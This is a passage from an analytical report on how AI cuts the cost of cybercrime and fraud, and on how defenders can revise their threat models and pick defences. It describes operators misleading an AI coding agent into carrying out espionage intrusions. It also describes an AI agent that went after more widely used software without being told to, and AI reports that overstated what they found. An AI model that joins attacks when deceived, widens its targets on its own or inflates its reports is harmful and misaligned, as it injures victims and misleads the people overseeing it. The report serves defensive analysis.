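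Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31 per cent of breaches, up from 20 per cent in the previous edition. The 31 per cent includes every exploited vulnerability, whether or not the attacker used AI, and a share can rise because other kinds of breach become rarer. Verizon (2026) notes that the data are from 2025 and predate the latest models.

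### How much offenders use AI, and for what

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what offenders tell one another. They selected 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025 from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums. They analysed about 3,200 closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. A second sample extended the study to July 2026.

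The research found great interest in AI but little disruption up to the end of 2025. People discussed at length the chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. People who could already program used ordinary AI models to save time, mainly on generic tasks. Beginners benefited little, and ready-made scripts already met most of their needs.

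AI had spread furthest in schemes that earn very little per item, such as websites filled with text to attract advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, offenders soon ran into other limits. Website owners complained that search engines' own AI summaries were taking their visitors. Romance scammers said potential victims had become warier or were talking to companion chatbots instead. Some forum members thought conversation with a real person had become more valuable as a result.

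From January 2026, AI became a normal programming tool on the forums. Users reported that prices for software services were falling and freelance work was becoming scarce, which is consistent with customers using AI instead of hiring programmers. Many people announced that they had finished an AI-assisted project, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Users also talked more about phone farms, which are collections of real phones that help automated accounts pass as genuine. So some offenders had plenty of software but still needed customers, and others needed phones.

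A study of open forums leaves out invitation-only groups, and people with a profitable method have reason to keep quiet about it. It could easily miss a case like the criminal zero-day that Google linked to AI. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming cybercrime, sellers would be offering tools and guides on the forums, as they did after earlier innovations.

Model providers can see what people ask AI to do, even when those people don't discuss it elsewhere. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixty-nine per cent had used AI to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5 per cent had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the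 period to 56 per cent in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise.

These 832 accounts cannot show what proportion of hackers use AI, since all of them belonged to people who did. The sample also leaves out people Anthropic did not catch and accounts it had too little information about. Verizon's report uses some of the same results, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

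### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

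The operators misled the company's programming agent, Claude Code, about the purpose of the work and connected it to standard open-source security-testing tools. A person chose each target. The AI then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. A person reviewed the results and decided whether to proceed. Once inside, the AI collected passwords, found which systems they opened, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. A person approved what to take. The AI also kept detailed records, and the group seems to have handed some of its access to other teams.

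In one example, the AI took one to four hours to find and exploit a vulnerability, and the operator spent two to ten minutes supervising it. Extracting a database took the AI two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Even with ten minutes of supervision for each hour of AI work, one person could in theory oversee six intrusions at once.

Anthropic estimated from the speed, number and pattern of requests that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But the AI's reports often overstated its findings. They included passwords that did not work and described public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check the results, which added to the human labour.

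Outside experts doubted parts of this account. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticized Anthropic for not publishing indicators of compromise, the technical traces other defenders need to look for the same attack. Experts cited in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought the company had probably exaggerated the AI's independence and played down the human role, and some suspected the claims were marketing.

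Even if the 80 to 90 per cent figure is correct, it does not measure how much labour the group saved. Anthropic could see activity on its own service, but not the time people spent building the surrounding software or using what they stole. A model that makes several requests a second can also account for most of the activity while a person does the hardest part. Anthropic published no costs, so nobody outside the group can tell whether each successful intrusion was cheaper than one by human hackers.

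### Larger cases in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several larger operations between December 2025 and August 2026. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Its AI agents searched for new vulnerabilities even when the operators were away.

Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into one software supplier and took about 200 of its customers' data. AI agents did nearly all the work. In a break-in at another supplier, an attacker used AI to help steal data from thousands of customer organisations.

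The best evidence that AI lets one person carry out more attacks is the campaign of a French-speaking activist who, working alone, attacked 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and got into at least 14. The month-long campaign used stolen access to AI, so somebody else paid for the tokens. Anthropic believes that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It also argues that lower costs make previously marginal targets worth attacking. However, the cases Anthropic describes are its most notable ones, not a representative sample.

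This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the operations. Two months earlier, Microsoft had described the method used in one of them, a Russian espionage campaign.

Further evidence comes from investigators who do not sell the models involved. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' research and incident-response team, Unit 42, describes a ransomware attack on a company in which AI agents did work that would normally take human operators about two weeks. Paubox reports that AI agents in another campaign compromised 85 accounts in the first four days of July 2026, and that the operation later reached at least seven energy companies. Investigators found an archive of 1,395 files documenting that operation.

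A third campaign suggests that automated attackers may still avoid small targets. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes an agent that found only 84 active installations of the software it was attacking and judged that probably none was exploitable. Without being told to, it then looked for a flaw in more widely used software. Searching cost the agent's operator very little, but a larger pool of targets still offered a better return.

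### Why losses have grown less than costs have fallen

AI cuts the cost per click of personalised phishing emails by a factor of 16, according to the Braunschweig figures. A small model can write a scam worker's daily messages for 4 per cent of what the cheapest worker costs. Yet reported losses rose by only 26 per cent in the United States and less than 10 per cent in Britain.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) considers an older version of this puzzle, why most internet users escape harm despite poor security. The common view that people are only as safe as their weakest defence holds against someone determined to break into one particular account. But an attacker who targets a million people faces what Florêncio and Herley call a "sum-of-effort" defence, because the return depends on everyone's precautions taken together. The attack must make money on average,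 after counting the attempts that fail. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Suppose it costs $1 to find a dog's name, and one name in 1,000 opens an account. The attacker breaks even if each opened account is worth $1,000. If AI can find each name for a cent, the break-even value falls to $10, and an attack that Florêncio and Herley dismissed becomes profitable. But if each attempt also requires $0.40 of non-labour inputs, the break-even value falls from $1,400 to $410, so the attack becomes only 3.4 times cheaper even though the research becomes 100 times cheaper.

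If labour makes up a share L of the cost per success, and AI makes that labour k times cheaper, the new cost per success is

1 − L + L/k

times the old one. However cheap AI becomes, the cost cannot fall below 1 − L of what it was. In the small scam operation that Elizen and colleagues priced, where L was 16 per cent, free software would let the same budget pay for at most 19 per cent more successes. If labour were half the cost, as it may have been at the Internet Research Agency, the number of successes could at most double. For criminals with budgets like these, even very cheap AI would not multiply losses many times over.

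Growth can also make the remaining inputs scarcer. If more fraudsters compete for the same money mules, the price of using one should rise. Criminals still have to get paid, and TeckNexus' *Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* reports that ransom payments are declining.

Defenders may stop some of the additional attacks. UK Finance says banks and card companies stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted fraud in 2025. If criminals doubled their attempts and the industry raised that share to 85p, losses would stay the same. Losses would also stay the same if criminals used AI to rob the same number of people with fewer staff and kept the savings. Losses could therefore stay flat even if criminals had replaced many workers with AI.

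### Whether the increase is delayed or hidden

The latest annual figures may be too old to show the effect. The FBI, UK Finance and Verizon data cover 2025, but AI became a normal programming tool on the forums in January 2026, and most of the larger hacking cases came after that. Hughes and colleagues also argue that cybercriminals are slow to turn new technology into a business because they have no outside investors, information spreads poorly among them, and many experiments fail.

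Delay explains the lack of visible effect better for hacking than for scams. Scam-compound workers were already using ChatGPT routinely by about the start of 2025, so if ChatGPT had multiplied what each of them could steal, the increase should have shown up in the 2025 losses. Full automation became clearly cheaper than workers only later, so delay could still explain why it has had little visible effect.

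Under-reporting is certainly large. The Federal Trade Commission estimates that Americans lost nearly $200 billion to fraud in 2024, about 12 times what victims reported to the FBI that year. But if victims report the same share of losses every year, the reported total still grows as fast as the true one. Under-reporting hides growth only if that share falls, which could happen if AI leads criminals to target more people who each lose too little to bother reporting it.

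British victims have a stronger reason to report fraud, because banks must reimburse many people tricked into making a payment. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that victims got back 88 per cent of eligible losses in the first year of these rules. Under-reporting is therefore a less convincing explanation for slow growth in Britain. But a government that loses secrets to espionage may not know it, and has no sum of money to report.

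Unmonitored use of open-weight models could explain why investigators attribute so few crimes to AI, but not why total losses are low, because victims lose the same amount whichever model the criminal used. Forum users also told one another that models they could run privately were slower and less capable than hosted ones, at least up to 2025.

On present evidence, bottlenecks are the better explanation for fraud. For hacking, the statistics are too old to distinguish a bottleneck from a delay.

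### Data that would separate the explanations

| Data | If bottlenecks limit the harm | If the harm is only delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that banks, email providers and phone companies block | Rise much faster than losses for years | Rise first, with losses catching up |
| Prices of mule accounts and phone numbers | Rise as attackers compete for them | Change little until more attackers adopt AI |
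| Takings of groups that adopted AI early | Little higher than other groups' | Much higher than other groups' |

Seized or leaked accounts would be the best source for the last row, especially if they covered the same group before and after it adopted AI. To measure unreported harm, governments could ask a random sample of people every year about their losses, including small ones. Police could also check seized computers for open-weight models to show how much AI use providers are missing.

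Language differences offer a natural experiment. AI should have reduced costs most for those targeting countries whose languages few criminals speak. If the language barrier protected people there, losses should grow faster in those countries than in English-speaking ones. If money mules are the main limit, losses should grow fastest where stolen money is easiest to move.

Analysts could make a similar comparison between types of crime. Investment fraud and romance fraud both require long conversations, and IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, recorded losses of $8.6 billion from the first and $929 million from the second in 2025. Credit card and cheque fraud, which usually requires much less conversation, cost $282 million. If cheaper conversation is increasing losses, the gap between these two groups should widen in the 2026 figures.

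## Revising a threat model when attacks become cheaper

A threat model records who might attack, what they want, what they can afford and what stops them. Many entries about what stops attackers depend on the money or labor an attack would take, such as "nobody would bother" or "this would take a specialist weeks". These entries can become wrong when AI takes over the work, even if nothing about the defender has changed and reported losses have so far grown only modestly.

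### The procedure

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to write scenarios describing the attacker, technique, stages of the attack and likely damage, then look for bottlenecks that AI could remove. A defender can revise an existing threat model in much the same way.

1. For each attacker, name the scarcest input, meaning the one that would still hold them back if their budget doubled. For a scam compound it may be senior staff who can extract money, and for a troll farm an audience.
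2. Recalculate the break-even target value, which is the least a successful attack on a target must yield for an attempt to pay. If an attempt costs c and has a chance p of making money, the break-even value is c/p.
3. Revise four things separately: which actors can attack, which targets are worth attacking, how many attempts to expect and how fast an attack unfolds.

The third step prevents the common mistake of raising every estimate because "the threat has doubled." Cheaper research on victims may bring in new targets without speeding up attacks. A tool that writes exploits within a day speeds up attacks, but a group that can't launder more money may still rob the same number of victims.

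### A worked example for a small firm

Suppose a lettings agency has 20 employees. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two employees can approve payments, and a criminal who deceives one of them can steal $20,000. The other 18 have nothing worth stealing except their email accounts, which a criminal can sell for $60 each.

A criminal who researches and writes each email personally spends $1.20 per attempt and has a 1 per cent chance of making a profit. The break-even target value is $1.20/0.01 = $120, so only two of the 20 employees, those who approve payments, are worth attacking. An AI-written email costs $0.03 and has a 0.4 per cent chance of making a profit, which lowers the break-even value to $7.50. The AI-written email is less than half as likely to make a profit, but its lower cost makes all 20 employees worth attacking.

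The two employees who approve payments should still expect personally written emails. These remain more profitable for any target worth more than $195 if the criminal can send each target only one email.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Criminals who write well in the agency's language | Also criminals who don't |
| Targets | 2 employees | 20 employees |
| Volume | 8 human-written emails a year | The same 8, plus 216 written by AI |
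| Speed | An afternoon to write to everyone | A few minutes |

The figure of 216 comes from assuming that attackers send one AI-written email a month to each of the 18 other employees for a year. The agency would have to check that rate against its own mail records, because the break-even value shows who is worth attacking but not how often attackers will try.

Before the change, the agency could expect 0.08 successful attacks a year, or one every 12 or 13 years. Afterwards it can expect 0.94 a year, nearly 12 times as many. Its expected losses grow much less, from $1,600 to about $2,900 a year if each stolen email account costs $1,500 to put right. The agency mainly needs a quick way to recover email accounts, but the two people who approve payments still account for more than half of the expected loss.

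The result depends little on how well AI writes and much more on non-labour costs. The $60 accounts remain worth attacking unless the chance of profit falls below 0.05 per cent, an eighth of the estimate. But if each attempt also requires $0.40 for accounts and delivery, the break-even value falls only from $160 to about $108, and the 18 employees are still not worth attacking.

### A quantitative model of ransomware

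A larger organisation or a government may want to estimate the harm from a whole type of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine types by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each attempt succeeds and the harm per success.

They publish one baseline in full. It describes criminal groups of about ten people who use ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The groups get in through known flaws in systems connected to the internet, and they also steal data and threaten to publish it. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees. Without useful help from AI, the estimated annual harm is

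10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

The groups make 2,000 attempts between them, and 128 succeed. The $0.8 million consists of about $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom, averaged over all victims, including the 70 per cent who don't pay. Only the ransom, a fifth of the harm, counts towards the attacker's break-even calculation.

The estimates behind these figures are rough. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 users of rented ransomware and narrowed them by group size, choice of victim and method to about ten groups. For the number of attempts, they assumed that six of a group's ten members work on attacks and that an average attempt takes one person about five days. That would allow six attempts a week, which they halved, to about 150 a year, because so small a group would struggle to manage six. From records of successful attacks, they estimated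 350 a year, and they settled on 200.

The table below varies one factor at a time across the range they considered plausible. For success, it varies only the first step, getting into the network. For harm, it combines their low figures for ransom and recovery, then their high figures.

| Factor | Baseline | Plausible range | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | $10 million to $410 million |
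| Attempts per group | 200 | 75 to 500 | $38 million to $256 million |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% | $43 million to $154 million |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.35 million to $1.9 million | $45 million to $243 million |

The number of groups is the least certain factor, so better intelligence about who is active would improve the estimate more than another test of what AI can do.

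The 6.4 per cent is the product of the chances of success at nine steps, such as getting in, gaining an administrator's powers and copying data out. If AI made the first step certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise only to 10.7 per cent. If it prevented a fifth of the failures at every step, the overall chance would rise to 12.3 per cent. Modest help throughout an attack can therefore raise the chance of success more than a breakthrough at one step.

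### Where multiplying misleads

Multiplying the factors assumes that each can change without affecting the others. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, each group succeeds 51 times a year instead of 13, and the formula gives $410 million of harm. But if each group's money launderers can handle the proceeds of only 15 successful attacks a year, a group that wants money has little reason to carry out more, and the harm stops at $120 million. If new groups have to share the same launderers, doubling the number of groups doesn't increase the harm.

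That limit is hypothetical. Murray and colleagues put the fee for laundering cryptocurrency at 1 to 3 per cent, but they set no limit on how much a group can launder. An analyst who suspects such a limit should replace "attempts × chance of success" with the smaller of that product and the number of successes the attacker can turn into money. The limit would not apply to a saboteur, who has no money to launder.

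New attackers may also succeed less often than existing ones. If AI brings in ten more groups that succeed half as often, the harm rises by 50 per cent to $154 million instead of doubling. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out how defenders respond.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor in the ransomware scenario would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular test problems. They also had language models play the part of experts, and used only the models for the other eight scenarios. The human experts predicted much larger increases in harm than the models did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

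The estimate for volume is probably the most out of date. The simulated experts thought a group using the best AI of October 2025 would most likely make about 215 attempts a year, barely more than the baseline, partly because more attempts bring more risk of detection. But if AI cut the work per attempt from five days to one, the staffing calculation that produced 150 attempts would give 750. The lone French-speaking activist whose campaign Anthropic described in 2026 attacked 42 targets in a month, a rate of about 500 a year. The comparison is imperfect because the activist didn't have to collect ransoms, but labour evidently didn't limit the campaign much.

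### What AI adds to cheap labour and to scarce skill

Marginal risk is the harm that AI adds to what attackers would have done without it. It is usually small where human labour is already cheap and plentiful. A troll farm that pays 9 cents for a comment can save at most 9 cents by automating it, and a scam compound already has hundreds of people to talk to victims. AI may make these businesses more profitable, but they could already do the same harm without it.

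AI increases the threat more where attackers could not easily hire the labour they needed. An attacker who could not recruit one of the few people able to write exploits had to give up the attack, however profitable it might have been.

Another reason some attackers couldn't use human labour at any price is that accomplices might talk. Suppose a crime needs nine accomplices, and each has a 5 per cent chance of going to the police. The chance that at least one does is 37 per cent. If AI replaces seven of them, that chance falls to 10 per cent. An organiser who would pay $100,000 to avoid arrest gains about $27,000 from this, even if all nine would have worked for nothing. The effect is largest for crimes that most people would refuse to join, because each person who refuses still knows about the plan.

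Marginal risk therefore depends on the attacker as well as the harm. A newcomer without a compound pays more for conversation than a syndicate that has one. The results from Murray and colleagues fit this only loosely. Of their nine scenarios, phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase in estimated harm, which makes sense if amateurs lacked the skill to research victims and write to them convincingly. Estimated harm from espionage by the most capable states fell, partly because the simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 would hinder already highly skilled people. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. Across all nine scenarios, there was no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI.

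If an analyst compares each new model only with the one before it, every release may seem to add little, while the total grows large over several years. Murray and colleagues avoid this by using as their baseline a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help.

### Organisations that relied on being overlooked

Murphy and Stone argue that AI adds the most risk for what they call "trailing-edge organizations", which spend little on security because they don't expect anyone to attack them. In the UK survey that found few businesses had a policy of prompt updates, only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone accept that spending so little may have been a reasonable gamble when skilled attackers were scarce.

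The ransomware baseline can be used to test their argument. Murray and colleagues put a Russian specialist's pay at about $30,000 a year, or $120 a working day, so five days of work cost $600. If tools and infrastructure add $300, an attempt costs $900. The chance that an attempt succeeds and the victim pays is 0.064 × 0.3, or 1.9 per cent, and the group keeps about 80 per cent of the ransom. An attempt therefore breaks even only if the ransom is at least $59,000. Suppose AI reduces the work to one day and costs $80. The attempt then costs $500, and the break-even ransom falls to $33,000. A firm that could pay $40,000, previously safe for the reason Murphy and Stone give, would now be profitable to attack.

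This supports them, but it also shows that non-labour costs limit the effect. Labour costs fall by four fifths, while the break-even ransom falls by less than half. Attackers can also still choose their victims, and a group that can collect only a fixed number of ransoms will prefer firms that can pay more. Small firms are most exposed to new attackers and to groups that could collect more ransoms than they do now.

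Murray and colleagues also found signs of a move towards smaller victims in their ransomware scenarios. AI increased the number of groups attacking small firms and the number of successful attacks on them, but made much less difference for large firms. In their scenarios for infrastructure such as power and water, however, the number of attackers grew more for large facilities than for small ones.

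Faster attacks may hurt under-protected organisations even if attackers were already interested in them. Equifax, an American credit-reporting agency, learned of a critical flaw in March 2017 and fixed most of its systems within days, but it overlooked one old application. Attackers broke in through it about two months later and went unnoticed for another 76 days, taking records on some 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had warned Equifax that it lacked an accurate list of its systems. If AI can write an exploit within a day of a fix appearing, a firm like this no longer has two months to find a system it missed. Other factors are also speeding up attacks. Murray and colleagues cite figures showing that the average time ransomware attackers spent inside a network had already fallen from 4.5 days in 2022 to under 24 hours in 2023.

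Murphy and Stone acknowledge that AI could help these firms defend themselves by keeping track of forgotten servers, reviewing code and spotting suspicious traffic. But each firm has a different mix of old systems, so installing such tools takes staff and money that these firms lack. They will benefit sooner from safer software made by others, provided they install the updates.

Murphy and Stone argue against waiting until attackers take notice before spending on security, because many firms would then be trying to hire the same few specialists at once, and modernising old systems can take years. Waiting may still be cheaper for the firm, because customers bear much of the harm when it loses their data. That harm is a reason for governments to act, but it won't persuade an owner who counts only the firm's own losses.

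The break-even calculation also doesn't cover attackers who don't need a profit. WannaCry, which spread through unpatched Windows computers in 2017, caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims sent the attackers about $250,000. The US government attributed the attack to North Korea, and the purpose of the attack remains unclear. For a saboteur, the threat model should record a budget and a goal instead of a break-even value.

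### How AI developers set their thresholds

AI developers revise threat models too, because their safety policies require stronger precautions once a model could help people do severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* reports that a model with High capability in cybersecurity could help attackers expand their operations by automating them from end to end, or could automate the discovery and exploitation of significant vulnerabilities. Either would remove a labour bottleneck, though the definition includes no cost threshold for deciding when one has been removed.

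Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, no higher than High.

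Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels. The company reserves "critical" levels for the threats that need the strictest precautions (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the addition but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

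Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) go further towards measuring cost directly. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to take a lot of time, money or skill. They propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods.

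To find the most expensive stages of a cyberattack, researchers asked ten of Google's offensive-security experts to estimate the days of work and other expenses needed at each stage to repeat 13 major attacks without AI, including WannaCry and the Equifax breach. The researchers priced the work at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least a tenth of an attack's total cost. Preparing the malicious software was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and made up 36 per cent of the cost on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and made up 19 per cent. Installing the software on the victim's systems made up only 3 per cent.

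On these averages, AI that made the malicious software free would cut the cost of an attack by 36 per cent. If it also made the research free, the cost would fall by 55 per cent, and an attacker could afford 2.2 attacks for the price of one. AI that scored well only on a test of installing malware would hardly change the cost. But Rodriguez and colleagues chose exceptionally damaging attacks and priced labour at many times a Russian specialist's pay. For a low-paid criminal group, equipment and services would take up a larger share of the budget, so AI would save a smaller share of the cost.

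Murray and colleagues criticise capability thresholds in general because they don't measure risk, so a developer can't tell how much a precaution reduces it. The thresholds also concern severe harm, whereas the lettings agency became worth attacking because of cheap, mediocre emails, which small models could write long before OpenAI rated any model Critical. There is a similar gap for propaganda, because OpenAI handles the risk of persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. An election official therefore couldn't learn from the framework's capability thresholds that influence campaigns had become cheaper.

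### When to revise again

A defender who has written down the assumptions behind each entry in a threat model can tell which news matters. Each of the following observations is a reason to review part of the model.

| Observation | What to revise |
|---|---|
| The cost per attempt or chance of success changes enough to bring the break-even value below what an excluded target is worth | Targets |
| An attacker's scarcest input becomes easier to get, such as money mules or reliable fake accounts | Volume |
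| An open-weight model can do something that previously needed a hosted model or a specialist | Actors |
| Attackers start exploiting new flaws sooner than the organisation can install fixes | Speed |
| A similar organisation suffers an attack that should not have been profitable | The break-even value, and whether the attacker wanted money at all |
| A developer reports that a model has reached a higher capability threshold, or may have | Actors and speed, before the model is widely available |
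| The organisation starts holding more valuable data or lets more people approve payments | Targets and harm per success |

A single report of an unusual attack should prompt a recalculation, but it need not change the result. The attacker may have made a mistake or used stolen AI access that cost them nothing. If several similar organisations report the same kind of attack, the old break-even value is probably wrong.

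An analyst should also date every price. If the cost of a given level of AI ability keeps falling by a factor of five to ten a year, a figure from last December is several times too high. That would hardly matter in the lettings agency's case, because AI-written emails are already cheap enough to make everyone a target. An outdated price matters much more for attacks that AI can carry out but that still cost slightly more than they earn.

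## Choosing defences by the costs they impose on attackers

A defender who knows which attacks have become cheaper can check whether each defence acts on a cost that AI has lowered. A filter that recognises reused wording forces an attacker to write something new, which used to take a person's time and now costs a fraction of a cent. When a bank closes a money mule's account, the fraudster has to find another account holder, and AI may help write the recruitment advert but can't supply the account.

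The break-even target value, c/p, shows how much the difference matters. The table gives this value for the lettings agency's two kinds of email, which cost the attacker $1.20 and $0.03 each.

| Extra defence | Personally written email | AI-written email |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $7.50 |
| Attacker has to write twice as much | $240 | $15 |
| Each attempt uses up $0.40 worth of accounts and phone numbers | $160 | $108 |

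Making the attacker write more was the better defence against people. Against AI, it is much better to use up accounts and phone numbers.

A defence can be worth having even if it deters nobody. One that stops nine attacks in ten prevents nine tenths of the harm, even when attempts are so cheap that attackers keep making them. But attackers may respond to a lower success rate by trying more often, so the defender still needs to know what each extra attempt would cost attackers.

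### Defences that relied on costly human effort

Bad grammar used to expose many frauds, because people who write well in the victim's language cost more to hire. Clumsy writing is still a reason for suspicion, but good writing is no longer reassuring, since even a small free model can produce it.

Filters that judge an email by its text have the same weakness, and the university's filter flagged almost none of the Braunschweig emails. Filters do better when they act on something the attacker has to pay to replace. Suppose a criminal buys an internet domain for $10 and sends 1,000 emails from it, which adds a cent to the cost of each. If email providers block the domain after 20 emails, the domain adds 50 cents to the cost of each, about 17 times what it costs to write the email with AI.

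About 10 per cent of the Braunschweig staff who received AI-written spear phishing clicked on it, despite the earlier warning. The study had no unwarned comparison group, so the warning's effect is unknown. Czybik and colleagues recommend adding personalised examples to awareness training. Training may help more by prompting staff to report phishing than by preventing clicks, because one report lets the security team block the sender for everyone.

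Czybik and colleagues also recommend reducing the public information that an attacker can link to an email address. An attacker who finds none has to send a generic email, but removing only some of it may not help. The AI-written emails did best against people with short profiles, although those people may have differed in other ways.

CAPTCHAs once made attackers hire human solvers, and free software can now get through some of them. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource*, point out a further weakness, which is that a CAPTCHA charges for opening an account but not for keeping it. They propose that platforms keep sending every account new puzzles with short deadlines. If one solver, whether a person or a machine, can answer at most τ puzzles in each period, then running s accounts for T periods takes at least

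sT/τ

solver-periods. In 600 trials, three AI models from 2024 and 2025 solved 97 to 100 per cent of the puzzles, but slowly enough that τ stayed below ten. If τ is 5, an attacker with 1,000 accounts needs 200 solvers working at once.

Needing many solvers is a serious cost only if each one is expensive. An attacker who can open another session with a model will hardly notice it, so the platform would have to tie each solver to something scarcer, such as a physical device. The price list compiled by Elizen and colleagues puts a phone at $48 a month, so 200 solvers with a phone each would cost $9,600 a month. Legitimate users would also have to keep answering puzzles, and many would probably leave.

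### Defences that make a deception useless

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device keeps the private key, and the website stores only the matching public one. When the user signs in, the website sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature. The device will use a passkey only with the website that registered it, so even if a well-written phishing email leads the user to a perfect imitation of a bank's login page, the attacker gets nothing that works at the real bank.

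Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) looked for ways around FIDO2's phishing resistance in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*. In one attack, a criminal relays a challenge from the real website to the victim, who signs it, and the criminal then logs in as the victim. They found that successful attacks need substantial effort and resources, and that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true".

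Passkeys could make phishing much more expensive for attackers. In the earlier example, a criminal robbed 36 accounts at a cost of $13.89 each. If nine tenths of the targeted accounts accepted only passkeys, the same campaign would rob about four, at roughly $139 each. AI that doubled the number of clicks would reduce the cost to $69 per account, still five times the original figure.

Most published measurements of passkeys concern convenience, not theft. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index* (2025) puts the average sign-in at 8.5 seconds with a passkey and 31.2 seconds with traditional multi-factor login, such as a password plus a texted code. *The State of Passkeys* (2026), also from the Alliance, reports 35 per cent lower helpdesk costs. The Alliance is the industry body behind passkeys and promotes them, and its figures don't show how many account thefts passkeys prevent. The figures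 do suggest that passkeys, unlike most defences, save users time.

In an April 2026 survey for the FIDO Alliance, 57 per cent of respondents said that employees' main daily sign-in still used a method vulnerable to phishing. Old systems and tight budgets were among the obstacles to replacing it. Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* (2026) reports that in September Microsoft began enabling passkeys automatically for business users who relied on text-message or voice codes, and that it will retire its own text and voice codes by February 2027.

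Attackers will probably turn to account recovery. If a user who loses a passkey can get back in with a password or a texted code, a thief who steals that password or code can get in too. *Google and Microsoft warn passkeys alone are not enough* (Çelebi, 2026) quotes Microsoft as warning, "Each account is only as secure as its weakest credential." In the FIDO Alliance survey, 89 per cent of organisations were confident that they could restore access to someone who had lost a passkey, but that figure doesn't measure their ability to refuse an impostor. A fluent AI voice makes it easier to impersonate a user on the phone to a helpdesk.

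Passkeys also don't prevent fraud when victims make the payment themselves. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, note that the login details, the device and the timing are all legitimate in these cases. A company can protect itself with a call-back check, in which an employee rings the person who supposedly asked for the payment, on a number already on file, before paying a new account. The fraudster doesn't receive that call, so they can't use a cloned voice to confirm the request.

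Suppose a call-back check at the lettings agency stops nine in ten fraudulent payment requests. The agency's expected annual loss from these requests falls from $1,600 to $160. The break-even value of a personally written email rises from $120 to $1,200, but a successful one brings in $20,000, so criminals can still expect to profit from targeting the agency.

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their work requires, which limits what a thief gains by deceiving any one of them. The agency could also require both of its approvers to agree to each payment. If an attacker has to deceive them separately, two personally written emails cost $2.40 and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deceiving both. The attack is then profitable only if the theft brings in more than $24,000, so it is no longer worthwhile.

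Two AI-written emails cost 6 cents and break even if a success is worth $3,750, so this attack would still be profitable on average. But a hundred attempts a year would succeed about once in 600 years, costing the agency an average of $32 a year. The larger danger is that the second approver trusts the first and doesn't check. If the second approves one in ten of the fraudulent requests the first has approved, personally written emails have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the attack is profitable again.

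### Cutting off the money

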